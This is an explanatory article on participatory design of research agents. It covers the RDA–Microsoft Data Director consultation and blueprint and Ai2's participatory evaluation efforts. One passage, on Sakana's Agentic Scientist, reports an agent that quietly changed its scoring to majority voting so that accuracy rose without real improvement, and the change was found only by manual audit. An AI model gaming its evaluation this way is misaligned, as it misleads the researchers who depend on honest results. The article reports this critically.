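# Participatory design of AI scientist systems: how research communities and the public shape automated research

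## What research agents are, and which decisions about them can be shared

Participatory design lets the people who will use a technology, or live with its effects, help decide how it works. Some research communities and some members of the public have begun to apply it to research agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps of a research project with some autonomy. People often call the most autonomous ones AI scientists. By default, the people who build such a system decide what it studies, how much it may do without asking for approval, and what happens to its results.

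*Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes scientific agents as systems that break a complex objective into smaller ones and coordinate many stages of work, sometimes with specialised sub-agents. A chatbot, by contrast, answers one request at a time. On the scale proposed in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a partial agent tests a hypothesis that a scientist supplies, while a full agent runs the entire research cycle and leaves people to set broad directions and judge the discoveries. The organisers of *AI for Science*, a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, complained that the label "AI scientist" covers everything from a tool to a system meant to found research programmes, and that "we cannot separate marketing from milestones" without shared definitions.

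The idea of a research agent is older than today's models. Between 2004 and 2009, the robot scientist Adam generated hypotheses about yeast genetics and ran experiments to test them. People supplied the logical model of the organism, the laboratory tests, the hardware and the space of hypotheses to search, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

### From a question to a paper

*A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) divides an AI scientist's work into six stages: literature review, idea generation, experiment preparation, experiment execution, scientific writing and production of the finished paper. Real systems rearrange these stages. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released one such system, The Agentic Scientist, as open-source software in October 2026. It does only computational research, so every experiment is a program.

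In *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), a project begins with a task specification. This consists of a starting program, a contract that fixes the form of a candidate solution, and an evaluation program that checks whether a candidate is correct and gives it a single score. Researchers can write the specification themselves or give a short brief to a drafting agent, though the agent may still fail on larger tasks.

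Several workers then search in parallel. In each cycle, one agent reads the record of earlier attempts and writes a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a rubric (a checklist the implementation must satisfy). Another agent writes the code, runs it and revises it within a fixed budget. A new program replaces the worker's best one only if it is correct and scores higher. At the end of the cycle, the worker shares its conclusions with the other workers.

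When the search is over, the system runs ablations on the winning program, changing one component at a time to see how much each mattered, and then further analyzes how the program behaves. A writing agent drafts the paper and a map that links each claim to the data behind it, and a separate agent checks the draft for overclaiming. The system does its own literature search only at this late stage. Sakana's earlier AI Scientist, described in Yamada, Lange and colleagues' *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), searched the literature right after generating ideas and discarded any that were too close to existing work.

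Sakana's researchers used a development version of the newer system to study Error Diffusion, a way of training neural networks without the usual method, backpropagation. They chose the research direction, the first rubrics and the benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules). One rubric barred the agents from reintroducing backpropagation in a hidden form. The system extended Error Diffusion from two-way to many-way classification and reached 96.7% accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits. People then checked every reference, removed several citations that did not support the claims, and changed a claim that one method "significantly exceeds" another to say that the two performed on par. Before submission, they added text equal to 17.5% of the draft and deleted 10.7%. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk.

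### The decisions someone has to make

Much of that paper's content followed from choices people made before any agent ran. For research agents in general, these choices concern the system's goals, its tools and data, how much it may do without approval, the tests it must pass, who gets credit, and how results reach other people.

Goals seem the hardest of these decisions to hand over, but a developer can still hand over much of the choice. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) distinguishes between choosing an area, choosing a question within it and choosing which outputs to show. In Fujimura's system, a person sets only the area, in one or two sentences, the agent picks its own question, and every run counts. When the instructions named computer science as the field, the agent proposed studies of caches and document retrieval. Fujimura then removed the field and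 added a sentence suggesting societal problems and open data. In the next run, with the same model, 14 of 15 candidate questions concerned societal problems, compared with none in the previous run, and the agent chose to study the monitoring of industrial chemicals in drinking water. Other instructions changed at the same time, so the added sentence may not explain the whole shift. Still, whoever writes the instructions seems to keep much of the control over an agent that is nominally free to choose.

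The available tools and data further limit what research agents can study. Fujimura reported five runs that went from question to revised paper with no research advice from people, and outside AI reviewers judged the papers at or near workshop level. Four of the five relied on the same kind of satellite data. The procedure required a recent technology with public outputs and public records to check them against, and few resources met all three conditions.

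Designers also decide how much an agent may do alone. Fujimura's runs involved no requests for permission. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) presents a system that pauses between rounds so that scientists can select, refine or replace its hypotheses. Separate audit agents trace claims and reproduce analyses.

Tests deserve more attention than they usually get, because an agent can exploit whatever a test leaves out. Lange and colleagues asked their system to improve the training of a language model on mathematics problems. In two of three runs with one of the underlying agents, the agent changed the scoring to use a majority vote over several attempts, although the original procedure allowed only one. Reported accuracy rose, but the training was no better. Nobody had written down that the scoring must stay fixed, so neither the evaluation program nor the rubrics detected the change, and the researchers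 found it only in a manual audit.

By contrast, a developer can hardly settle credit and release alone, because they depend on research norms, the rules of conduct that a research community expects its members to follow. Yamada and colleagues submitted three machine-written papers to a 2025 workshop with the organisers' consent, and one scored above the average threshold for acceptance. They withdrew it, as they had planned to do whatever the outcome, because the community had not yet set standards for disclosing and evaluating such work. Sakana handled the Error Diffusion paper differently, with human authors who put their names to it and remain responsible for its methods and claims.

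Most of these decisions stay inside the developing organisation. At OpenAI, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models), agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation by mid-August 2026. The company's staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. The document also says that whether and how to pursue AI that improves itself must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", but it describes no procedure for making them. Agents may also take over some of the decisions that staff now make. Fortune (2026) reported that the automated researcher OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 could set its own research questions.

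In central development, one company or government programme decides the goals, tests and rules of a research agent. The Genesis Mission, a US government programme that mobilises 17 national laboratories, is an example.

### Degrees of participation

The usual scale for measuring how far outsiders share in decisions comes from city planning. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. The paper defines participation as "a categorical term for citizen power". The University of Waterloo's *Image Description* of the ladder groups its eight rungs into three bands. Manipulation and therapy, at the bottom, are non-participation, in which officials set out to educate or "cure" people. Informing, consultation and placation are degrees of tokenism. Partnership, delegated power and citizen control, at the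 top, are degrees of citizen power.

The most important distinction for research agents is between consultation and shared decisions. In a consultation, the organiser asks people for their views but still makes the decision. In a shared decision, the participants' choices bind the developer or become the design itself. Arnstein allowed that asking for opinions can be a legitimate step towards fuller participation, but called consultation on its own "still a sham", as reprinted in Connection Newspapers' *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, because nothing assures people that anyone will take their concerns into account. *The Right to AI* (2025) places ordinary practice among AI developers at informing or consultation at best.

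Writers on participatory AI add that a consultation can do harm by lending legitimacy to a decision it did not affect. Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano call this "participation washing" in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022). *RelAItionship Building* (2025) summarises the criticism that participatory methods benefit designers at the participants' expense and manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions. *ONION* (2025) notes a related worry that some people contribute without knowing it and therefore get neither influence nor pay.

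*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that participation becomes more than a gesture when participants hold power independently of the institution. Participatory design began as a political project, and in UTOPIA, one of its founding projects in Scandinavia, workers had a legal agreement backed by a trade union. When designers of computer interfaces later adopted Arnstein's ladder as a rubric, most of them dropped the condition of independent power. *The urban right to AI* (2026) makes the point in more practical terms, arguing that consultation is not enough while control over the agenda, access to data and the evaluation criteria remains centralized.

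This is a demanding standard, and it makes more sense to place an arrangement on the ladder separately for each decision than to give it a single rung. A developer might, for example, let scientists write every test but give them no say in what the system is for.

### Whether the value of a discovery depends on human values

One argument for giving outsiders a say in research is that no experiment can establish what is worth finding out. *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* (Tan, 2025) treats science as a problem of allocating limited money, time and attention. Every choice of topic then reflects somebody's priorities, and a machine that made the choice could not be held accountable for it.

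Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that accountable people should judge which questions matter, even if AI systems outperform human researchers at the core tasks of science. Stakeholders, including affected communities, would keep authority over the goals, priorities and uses of research, while researchers would keep authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp, because how much evidence is enough depends on how serious an error would be.

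Heidari and Mohseni argue that even an AI that knew exactly what people value would not replace public deliberation about research. Following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, they hold that communities work out what is significant by deliberating, and that an AI's knowledge could no more replace this process than a flawless election forecast could replace the vote. The analogy will persuade those who think that a fair process gives a decision its authority, but it will be less persuasive to a patient who is waiting for a treatment and cares only that someone finds it. Heidari and Mohseni concede that extreme urgency can justify putting speed ahead of understanding. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reaches a similar view through policy, calling the selection of objectives "a political and ethical decision". Its recommendations include community representation, patient involvement,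 benefit-sharing agreements and a chance to appeal.

However, many research tasks have a clear measure of success. A proof checker can certify a proof that no human has understood, and voting on its correctness would make no sense. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate in mathematics and program search takes almost no resources, and that systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems open for decades. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a system for writing scientific software that found improvements wherever a program could compute the score. Heidari and Mohseni themselves would delegate validation, the checking of results, more freely than any other phase.

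The reply is sound, but it doesn't question the measure. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Krishnan (2026) argues that the McNamara fallacy, focusing on what is easy to count and neglecting the rest, already influences which problems these systems work on. Even a good measure can hide a trade-off. In one of Sakana's experiments, a method for analysing tables of data raised one kind of accuracy and lowered another, and no program could determine which kind mattered more. Biomedicine is harder still because each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so Zitnik leaves the choice of experiments to scientists.

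Outside input can therefore help most with setting goals, choosing tests and deciding on release, and least with running experiments. But deliberation is slow and narrow interests can capture it, which is part of the case for central development. Heidari and Mohseni would reserve deliberation for sufficiently important decisions.

### Four questions for any arrangement

Four questions help distinguish a real share of control from a token one: who took part, who set the agenda, how the organisers combined the input, and what changed.

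Specialists, volunteers and a representative sample of the public bring different knowledge and have different grounds for speaking on behalf of others. It also matters whether they hold power that the developer cannot withdraw, as the workers in UTOPIA did.

Agenda-setting means choosing the options or questions that participants face. If the developer draws up the list, people can vote freely on every item and still decide very little. Fujimura's runs suggest that a single sentence nobody votes on can make a large difference.

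There also has to be a way to turn input into a decision. An editor who summarises comments has wide discretion over what to keep. A counting rule leaves less discretion, but someone still has to choose the rule, and a different rule might produce a different winner from the same votes.

The last question is usually the hardest to answer because it requires a comparison with what the developer would have done anyway. A new clause in a specification, a different test or a delayed release is good evidence of influence if there is a record of the earlier plan. Without that record, a developer's statement that it listened is weak evidence.

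## The Research Data Alliance: a community writes the specification for an agent

The Research Data Alliance (RDA) and Microsoft put their starting assumptions in writing when they asked researchers which agents they wanted, so anyone can compare them with the design that followed. The RDA is a membership organisation for people who work with research data. It launched in 2013, is free for individuals to join, and had more than 16,700 members in June 2026, including researchers, data professionals, publishers, funders and policymakers.

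Between November 2025 and August 2026, the RDA went from an open survey to a specification that describes what an agent must do and how it must behave, so that others can build it. The agent, called the Data Director, would help researchers prepare their data for publication. It would do much less than an AI scientist, and would not judge whether the research itself is sound.

### Eleven candidates and 83 answers

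Microsoft's talks with about 50 UK research institutions produced a list of eleven possible agents, covering research from the first grant application to the final impact report. In November 2025 the Research Data Alliance (RDA) and Microsoft consulted a wider public on all eleven. The RDA's report on the consultation describes the list as a non-exhaustive starting point, with no promise to build any of the agents.

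The consultation consisted of four online sessions and an anonymous survey. The sessions, spread across time zones, drew 70 participants from 190 registrations. The survey took 15 minutes, ran through November and was open to everyone, whatever their experience with AI. Respondents read a short description of each candidate, rated its usefulness on a four-point scale or answered "unsure", and could suggest improvements. They could also propose other capabilities for each stage of research, but nobody rated those proposals.

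The survey had 1,359 views, and 83 people in 25 countries completed it. Another 119 started it but did not finish. Of those who completed it, 44 were in Europe, 16 in North America, 15 in Oceania, five in Asia and three in Africa. No complete response came from China, India or South America. Researchers and scientists were the largest group, with 33 respondents, and 59% of all respondents were RDA members.

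Almost nine in ten respondents had used AI in their work, but 55.4% had never used an agent and another 12% were unsure whether they had. Most were rating a description of something they had not tried. People who have spent years documenting datasets can still judge whether they would welcome help, but perhaps not whether an agent would do the job reliably.

### How the scoring rule affects the ranking

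The RDA converted the ratings into a weighted score, counting "very useful" as four points, "somewhat useful" as three, "not very useful" as two and "not useful at all" as one. The score is the total points divided by the number of valid answers, which exclude "unsure". For the Literature Librarian, 40 people answered "very useful", 31 "somewhat useful", one "not very useful" and six "not useful at all". That gives 160 + 93 + 2 + 6 = 261 points over 78 valid answers, or 3.35 out of 4.

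| Candidate agent | Proposed task | "Very useful" | Valid answers | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature Librarian | Find articles from questions in everyday language | 40 | 78 | 3.35 |
| Data Director | Prepare and share research data | 38 | 75 | 3.24 |
| Funding Finder | Match research ideas to grants and help with applications | 40 | 77 | 3.18 |
| Literature and Data Wrangler | Find gaps and overlaps in existing research | 36 | 76 | 3.05 |
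| Research Refiner | Adapt presentations to different audiences | 28 | 77 | 3.04 |
| Resource Finder | Locate university facilities and services | 30 | 77 | 3.01 |
| Research Reporter | Fill in impact reports for funders | 22 | 66 | 2.97 |
| Research Assessment Supporter | Prepare submissions to national evaluations | 20 | 60 | 2.97 |
| Collaboration Catalyst | Suggest collaborators | 28 | 76 | 2.93 |
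| Publication Preparer | Choose journals and adapt manuscripts | 24 | 76 | 2.86 |
| Ethics Reviewer | Identify ethical issues and explain requirements | 23 | 73 | 2.75 |

Under a simpler rule that counted only "very useful" answers, the Literature Librarian and the Funding Finder would tie for first with 40 each, and the Data Director would fall to third with 38. By share of valid answers, the Funding Finder would come first with 51.9%, followed by the Literature Librarian with 51.3% and the Data Director with 50.7%. The Data Director beats the Funding Finder under the weighted rule partly because fewer people called it "not useful at all" (six, compared with ten for the Funding Finder).

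Counting enthusiasts makes sense if a tool needs only a core of committed users, while the weighted score makes more sense if a whole institution will have to use it. The RDA defended its method as the most effective way to represent the full range of views, but conceded that people draw the line between "very" and "somewhat" useful in different places. The method also assumes that each step on the scale is worth the same, which nobody checked with the respondents.

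The sample is too small to rank the leading candidates reliably under either rule. If the 83 respondents had been a random sample, the 95% margin of error on each of the top three scores would be about plus or minus 0.2 points. The Literature Librarian led the Data Director by only 0.11 points, and the Data Director led the Funding Finder by 0.06. If two people had changed their rating of the Funding Finder from "not useful at all" to "very useful", it would have overtaken the Data Director. The 0.59-point gap between the Literature Librarian and the Ethics Reviewer is less likely to be due to chance. Because the same people rated every candidate, comparing each person's own ratings would be more precise, and the RDA has published the anonymised responses needed to do this.

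The respondents were not a random sample, however. The RDA promoted the survey at its own plenary, on its website and through its mailing lists. Because the organisation is devoted to data sharing, the survey probably drew a disproportionate number of people who want help with it. Recruiting more respondents in the same way would not have corrected that bias.

Other results from the consultation also give reason not to read much into the exact order. In the live sessions, participants ranked the candidates instead of rating them. The Data Director came first in two of the four sessions, while the Literature Librarian ranged from second to tenth. The RDA attributed such differences partly to time pressure. North American respondents, of whom there were only 16, gave their highest score to the Collaboration Catalyst, which was among the bottom three in both Europe and Oceania.

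Answers also differed by profession. Researchers and scientists, the Data Director's main intended users, gave it 2.97, well below its overall score of 3.24. Research organisations (12 respondents) ranked it first and libraries (seven) ranked it joint first. People who support researchers may feel the problem more keenly than researchers do, but both of these groups are small.

The written comments were probably more informative than small differences in the scores. Many people doubted that some of the tasks needed an agent, since a well-kept database or an ordinary search engine would be cheaper. Critics of the Ethics Reviewer argued that an ethics application exists to make researchers think, so automating it would defeat the purpose. Others thought the agent could help people work through complicated guidelines, as long as it did not judge the applications.

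### Why the second-ranked agent went ahead

The RDA chose the Data Director over the top-ranked candidate, the Literature Librarian. In late March 2026 it held information sessions on the Data Director and the Funding Finder but not on the Literature Librarian, according to the timeline in its *RDA and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. By 15 April, when it issued the working group's entry in *Statements of Work* (2026), it had made the Data Director its priority because that tool aligned most closely with the RDA's mission and guiding principles. The final specification, *Data Director Agentic AI Tool Blueprint* (2026), gives the same reason.

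The reason is sensible, because the RDA knows a great deal about data and has no special standing in literature search. Respondents had also pointed out that existing products already did much of the Literature Librarian's job, and had wondered whether libraries' contracts with publishers would allow an agent access. The survey could not confidently rank the top three, so choosing the Data Director did not override a clear public preference.

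Even so, the organisers kept control of the decision. The survey report did not state who would choose the "priority agentic AI tool" to be developed in the next phase, or by what criteria. Respondents did not rate alignment with the RDA's mission. The choice also fitted the organisers' earlier conclusions. Microsoft's UK talks had identified data preparation as a widespread difficulty, and an earlier RDA-Microsoft collaboration had recommended investment in automating it.

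The agenda was therefore set twice, first when Microsoft's talks produced the eleven candidates and again when the organisers picked from the shortlist. The survey may have ruled out unpopular options such as the Ethics Reviewer, which would have been awkward to pursue, but it is harder to show that it changed the organisers' minds. Participants were consulted at this stage and had most of their influence later, in the drafting.

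### Writing the specification

The Data Director working group held two sessions a week for eight weeks between April and June 2026. It was open to anyone and had 104 members by July. The blueprint names 79 authors, including RDA staff and two Microsoft software engineers. Sixteen of the 79 are data stewards, data curators or librarians by job title. They already do by hand much of what the agent would do, and they know where that work goes wrong.

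Members worked in shared notes and on an online whiteboard, where they added steps to the design and questioned their order. RDA and Microsoft staff ran the sessions, and the acknowledgements single out the Microsoft engineers for their work on the technical architecture. The organisers used Anthropic's model Claude to help analyse the material and write the text, which the authors and members then reviewed. The Research Data Alliance describes no voting rule for settling disagreements, so the people who turned weeks of discussion into a document must have had considerable discretion.

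The specification sets out 14 principles. The first requires the agent to support the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. When data concern Indigenous peoples, the agent must also apply the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Others make openness the default, require the agent to explain its recommendations in terms non-specialists can follow, and call for a record of everything it does.

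Several principles fit poorly with Microsoft's business of selling cloud computing. An implementation must not depend on cloud infrastructure, no single vendor may become a point of failure, and computing close to the user is the default. This suggests that Microsoft did not simply dictate the design. However, the company published no draft of its own for comparison, so nobody can tell how much the group changed what Microsoft would have written alone.

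The principles also conflict with one another. For example, a country may forbid its data from leaving its territory, while the only computing available to a small institution is a cloud service abroad. The blueprint leaves such conflicts to whoever builds the agent, who must document the reasoning behind each decision and show it to users and auditors.

Twelve functional requirements translate the principles into tasks. Seven are mandatory: drafting metadata (structured information that describes a dataset), suggesting standard vocabularies and file formats, checking metadata quality, drafting documentation, exchanging metadata between institutions, supporting persistent identifiers and logging the agent's actions. Four are strongly recommended and one is optional. Suggesting a repository is among the strongly recommended tasks, although it was one of the three functions in the original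 survey description. An institution that must provide that service should treat it as mandatory. Another 17 requirements cover qualities such as security, reliability and affordability.

One small but well-documented change to the design concerned persistent identifiers, which keep a dataset findable if its web address changes. The survey had described an agent that would issue them itself, but some respondents objected that issuing them costs money and that repositories already do it. In the blueprint, the repository issues the identifier, and the agent only prepares the necessary metadata and tells the researcher what the chosen repository offers.

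The process flow has six phases: setting up before data collection, checking legal and policy constraints, choosing a repository, preparing data and metadata, depositing the data, and maintaining them after publication. A researcher who has already collected data enters at the second phase. The agent helps check what the funder, journal and institution require, and whether the data are sensitive or under embargo. If the project has a data management plan, the agent compares the proposed sharing with it and refers any mismatch to a person.

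The repository is chosen next because its rules determine what the metadata must look like. The agent then drafts the metadata and a data dictionary, but it has to ask the researcher for what it cannot infer, such as units and the codes for missing values. If the field has no standard vocabulary, the agent must say so rather than silently substitute general terms. Quality checks come before submission, while the researcher can still correct mistakes. After publication, the agent can suggest better metadata and links to related work. The agent logs its activity throughout all six phases.

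Eight weeks was too short to cover everything members wanted, so the group confirmed 14 of the 47 possible uses listed in the blueprint and postponed the other 33. The postponed uses include all three under privacy and compliance and the only one on Indigenous data. The CARE principles are formally binding, but the blueprint acknowledges that there is no agreed method for assessing whether an agent follows them. It leaves builders to work directly with the communities concerned.

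### From minimal oversight to human approval

Participation most clearly changed how much the agent may do alone. In November 2025 the organisers defined agentic AI as systems "capable of autonomous operation with minimal human oversight". Under the August 2026 blueprint, the agent may draft and suggest, but "no consequential action may proceed without explicit human approval". It may not deposit data or take any other irreversible step on its own. It must also act for a named person, or for an institution with a designated person who answers for it.

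The shift built up over several months. Survey respondents wanted scientists to keep control of their metadata, and people at the live sessions worried about errors spreading through automated research. In March 2026, 100 people attended an information session on agents. The Research Data Alliance's *What is Agentic AI?* reports that the session produced ideas for the blueprint, including human oversight at key points and third-party evaluation. The working group then made approval a principle. The final text describes this as the group's considered judgement and states that it supersedes the earlier definition.

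This is better evidence of influence than most consultations produce, because the earlier position is on record and the later one directly contradicts it. The contrast is a little weaker than it looks, since the November wording defined a category of software for a survey and nobody had proposed it as a rule for the Data Director. The organisers might also have added some human checks anyway. Still, a working group that had only filled in the organisers' template would probably have kept the November definition.

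The protection this rule gives depends on the builders, who must define when a person reviews the agent's work. They must also specify, for each workflow, whether someone has to approve an action in advance or only monitor the agent with the power to override it. A test can confirm that an approval button exists and that the agent cannot bypass it. The Research Data Alliance acknowledges that only studies of real users could show whether people exercise any judgement when they press the button.

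The rule may also loosen. According to the blueprint, decisions about oversight will need review as agents become more competent, and one idea for later versions is to have another AI agent check the work before a person looks at it. Unlike human oversight, the suggested third-party evaluation is not part of version 1.0. Organisations assess their own implementations, and independent checking is only a possibility for version 2.0.

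### Comments that arrived after the drafting

The RDA released a first draft on 29 June 2026 and took public comments until 28 July. It then published a log of 20 items and what became of each, which many public consultations don't do. Four people submitted the 20 items, and 16 came from Francis Crawley, who was already a listed author of the blueprint.

Crawley mainly argued that the draft had plenty of language about people giving assent and none about refusal, halt or veto. An approval rule lets a person say no when the agent asks, but it does not necessarily let them stop a process already under way or refuse without justifying the decision. Crawley proposed a new principle, "Refusable by Design", under which an accountable person could halt any workflow without giving a reason. Related amendments would have recorded each halt, omitted the name of the person who called it from routine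 reports, and treated a complete absence of halts as something to investigate.

The RDA deferred 15 of the 20 items to a future version 2.0, saying that new principles, requirements and structural changes needed the working group's discussion and agreement. The five it accepted clarified or expanded the existing text without adding requirements. One made explicit that a decision not to share data is a valid outcome of checking the data management plan, not a failure. Another, also from Crawley, added the passage acknowledging the move away from minimal oversight.

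There is a fair argument for the deferrals to version 2.0, since a design that many people built together over eight weeks should not change because one person sent persuasive comments at the end. But work on version 2.0 may never take place, because the agreement under which the RDA and Microsoft supported the working group has ended, and the RDA has neither the mandate nor the capacity to keep running the group. The log includes an invitation for anyone willing to support a second version to get in touch.

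The blueprint also lists design questions that the group could not answer. One is whether the principle of openness should give more weight to consent and to the authority of the communities that the data come from. Another is whether an operator may use researchers' queries to improve the underlying model. A third, which the document treats as the key question for community governance, is how to monitor the agent's safety over time and when to suspend it. Members also had doubts about the name "Data Director" because it might suggest that the agent gives the orders. Alternatives included "Research Data Assistant" and "Data Concierge".

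### Who will build it

When version 1.0 appeared on 5 August 2026, it was awaiting endorsement by the RDA's Council and had no reference implementation (a working version that other builders could copy or test against). Microsoft, by far the largest prospective builder, has confirmed that it intends to adopt the blueprint "within its own commercial context".

The other potential implementers on the list have mostly made smaller commitments. The universities of Sheffield and Oxford have expressed interest but have no formal plan. The EGI Foundation, which provides computing services for research, has components that could form part of an implementation. The company Axius SDC has mapped its product to the requirements and offered it as a candidate. A member at the University of California is developing a prototype that draws on the group's work but has a different structure. Another member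 suggested giving the blueprint to a coding agent to see whether it was detailed enough to build from, but nobody had tried this by August.

None of them is obliged to follow the specification faithfully. The licence lets anyone reuse the text with attribution, including for commercial products. An organisation that claims alignment is supposed to meet the mandatory requirements, but it judges for itself whether it does. The blueprint favours open-source software but does not forbid proprietary versions. Microsoft could follow the approval rule closely, but it could also interpret "consequential" narrowly, and the working group would have no formal way to object.

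The arrangement thus divides control in an unusual way. Participants shared in the decisions during drafting, unlike in the survey, because their choices became the specification. Whoever pays for the software still decides whether to build it and, for the most part, how. Contributors were not paid, and a large company may now profit from their work, an exchange that critics of participatory design warn about. In return, the specification is public, so a university or a competitor can build from the same text, and users can check whether a product that claims to follow it meets the published requirements.

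NASA's Accelerated Knowledge Discovery community invites scientists to contribute agents and revise draft norms. Scientists who contribute agents directly influence what software exists, an influence the RDA's working group did not have. But this favours people who can build agents, whereas a librarian with no programming experience could help write the Data Director's requirements.

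## Ai2: scientists define and judge the tests that agents must pass

Under the Data Director's specification, its builders assess their own work. Outsiders who write tests can influence an agent in a different way, without joining the team that builds it, because developers tend to improve what is measured. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, builds research agents and has also tried several forms of shared evaluation, in which outside researchers write the tasks, judge the answers or both.

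A test can shape agents directly when it is used to train them. According to Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), General Reasoning, a company that builds infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), has turned one of Ai2's coding tests into a training environment. An agent that trains there is rewarded for whatever the test's designers chose to score. Usually the effect is less direct, and tests influence what developers work on. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) found that agents understood scientific literature better than they ran experiments, perhaps because developers had concentrated on literature, or because such work may simply suit language models. In either case, developers have less reason to work on a quality that no test covers, and they can overfit to a single score without improving the research.

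### What 17 scientists asked for

On 25 November 2026, Ai2 published findings from interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. The interviewers found the scientists through a network of researchers from earlier survey work, according to Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) notes that all 17 were US researchers and that Ai2 did not give the interview dates. The interviewers asked where scientists would welcome an agent's help, what could go wrong, and what safeguards they would need before trusting an agent with their own studies.

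Much of the safety work on scientific AI concerns catastrophic risks in areas such as biology and nuclear physics. Ai2 asked because it also wanted to know whether an agent follows the ordinary standards of responsible conduct in the field where it is used.

From the answers, Ai2 identified five dimensions of trust:

- **Validation:** researchers can check the result and the method behind it.
- **Privacy:** the agent protects sensitive information, such as data about people who took part in a study.
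- **Objectivity:** researchers can recognise bias. Some interviewees worried about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.
- **Accountability:** it is clear who must verify AI-assisted findings and stand behind them.
- **Transparency:** researchers can see how the agent reached its answer.

Most benchmarks cover only part of the first dimension, because they compare a final answer with a correct one. An agent could pass such a test after opening confidential files without authorisation.

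The scientists disagreed about how much of their work to hand over to AI. Many would gladly give it data processing, coding, documentation and administration, which would leave them more time for fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas. Some were excited about faster progress, while others feared for the role of human scientists. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach later. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing from producing it. Testing an agent's output cannot resolve that doubt, because the possible harm is to the user. The interviewees' proposals included training in AI use, and they considered it urgent to develop and enforce guidelines.

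Ai2's longer-term goal is a participatory benchmark, in which scientists would help define the research practices and safety requirements that agents must meet. A literature test could check whether an agent overlooks contradictory evidence. A coding test could check whether the agent's program works and whether the agent opens files it isn't authorised to access. For data processing, evaluators could compare an agent's methods and results with those of an established human workflow.

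Ai2 describes these tests as proposals that it still has to develop with scientists. So far it has held a consultation, in which it chose the questions and grouped the answers. Deciding on the tests together would require a way to resolve disagreements between fields. For example, a clinical researcher might fail an agent for sending a file to an outside server, while an astronomer working with public images would see no harm in it. Separate standards for each field would allow for that difference, but they would make a single score hard to interpret.

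### How larger studies compare

Seventeen interviews can reveal a concern that a developer had missed, but they cannot show how common it is. In *Science at the Frontier*, a much larger study of what scientists do with AI, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request required greater expertise.

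A third may be an undercount, because someone who opens the cited paper in another window leaves no trace in the chat. Several of Ai2's interviewees described checking answers against the original publications. The study also found that scientists exploring research directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, so some already let it help choose their goals. Of those who answered an accompanying survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. That figure calls for some caution, because everyone in the study had enrolled in an OpenAI plan and all three authors work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor.

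In surveys by the publisher Wiley, the share of researchers concerned about hallucinations, in which a model presents invented information as fact, rose from 51% in 2024 to 64% in 2025, Futurism reported. Use of AI rose from 45% to 62% over the same period. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), a study in which researchers spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked, offers a possible explanation for why concern persisted as use grew. Participants gained confidence gradually by auditing the AI's logic, and they trusted it only with lower-stakes tasks.

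### SciArena: researchers vote on answers

Aiken (2026) points out that a benchmark usually needs an answer key, and many research tasks have none. Ai2 encountered this problem when it worked with researchers at Providence, a US health system. Ai2 reported that its hypothesis generator, AutoDiscovery, produced ideas that looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense until the researchers supplied context.

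SciArena, which Ai2 ran with Yale University and other partners, used researchers' judgement instead of an answer key. It opened to the public on 1 July 2025, and Ai2 retired it on 15 July 2026. It compared the language models that many agents are built on, but not complete research agents such as OpenAI's Deep Research.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which users judged models' answers to their questions about the scientific literature. For each question, the system searched a large collection of papers and selected the 30 most relevant passages. It gave the same passages to two randomly chosen models, each of which wrote a long answer with citations. The user read both answers without knowing which models had written them, then voted for one, declared a tie or marked both as bad.

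The organisers first recruited 102 researchers to vote. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and experience with AI literature tools, and received an hour of training. Members of the public could also vote, but their votes counted only if they consented to the use of their data and passed checks for suspicious behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues reported 20,832 votes by January 2026, whereas Ai2's *SciArena* (2025), in an update posted when the site closed, gives 3,919 votes from 1,693 users. The smaller number probably covers only the public site. If so, the 102 recruited researchers, rather than the broader community, cast about four-fifths of the votes or more, whether or not the larger number includes the public votes.

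The panel's members were selected, but they did not represent scientists in general. They had to have experience with AI tools, which excluded people who avoid them and might have judged the answers more harshly. In the panel's defence, judging an answer about RNA chemistry takes a chemist, and a representative sample would contain very few. There is also evidence that the judgements reflected more than personal taste. When a second expert from a similar background judged 400 of the same pairs, the two agreed 82% of the time. Voters who judged the same pairs again at least two weeks later gave the same judgement 94% of the time.

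The public votes were somewhat less reliable. Three of the paper's authors reviewed a sample and felt able to assess 133 votes. They judged 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong.

### How votes become a ranking

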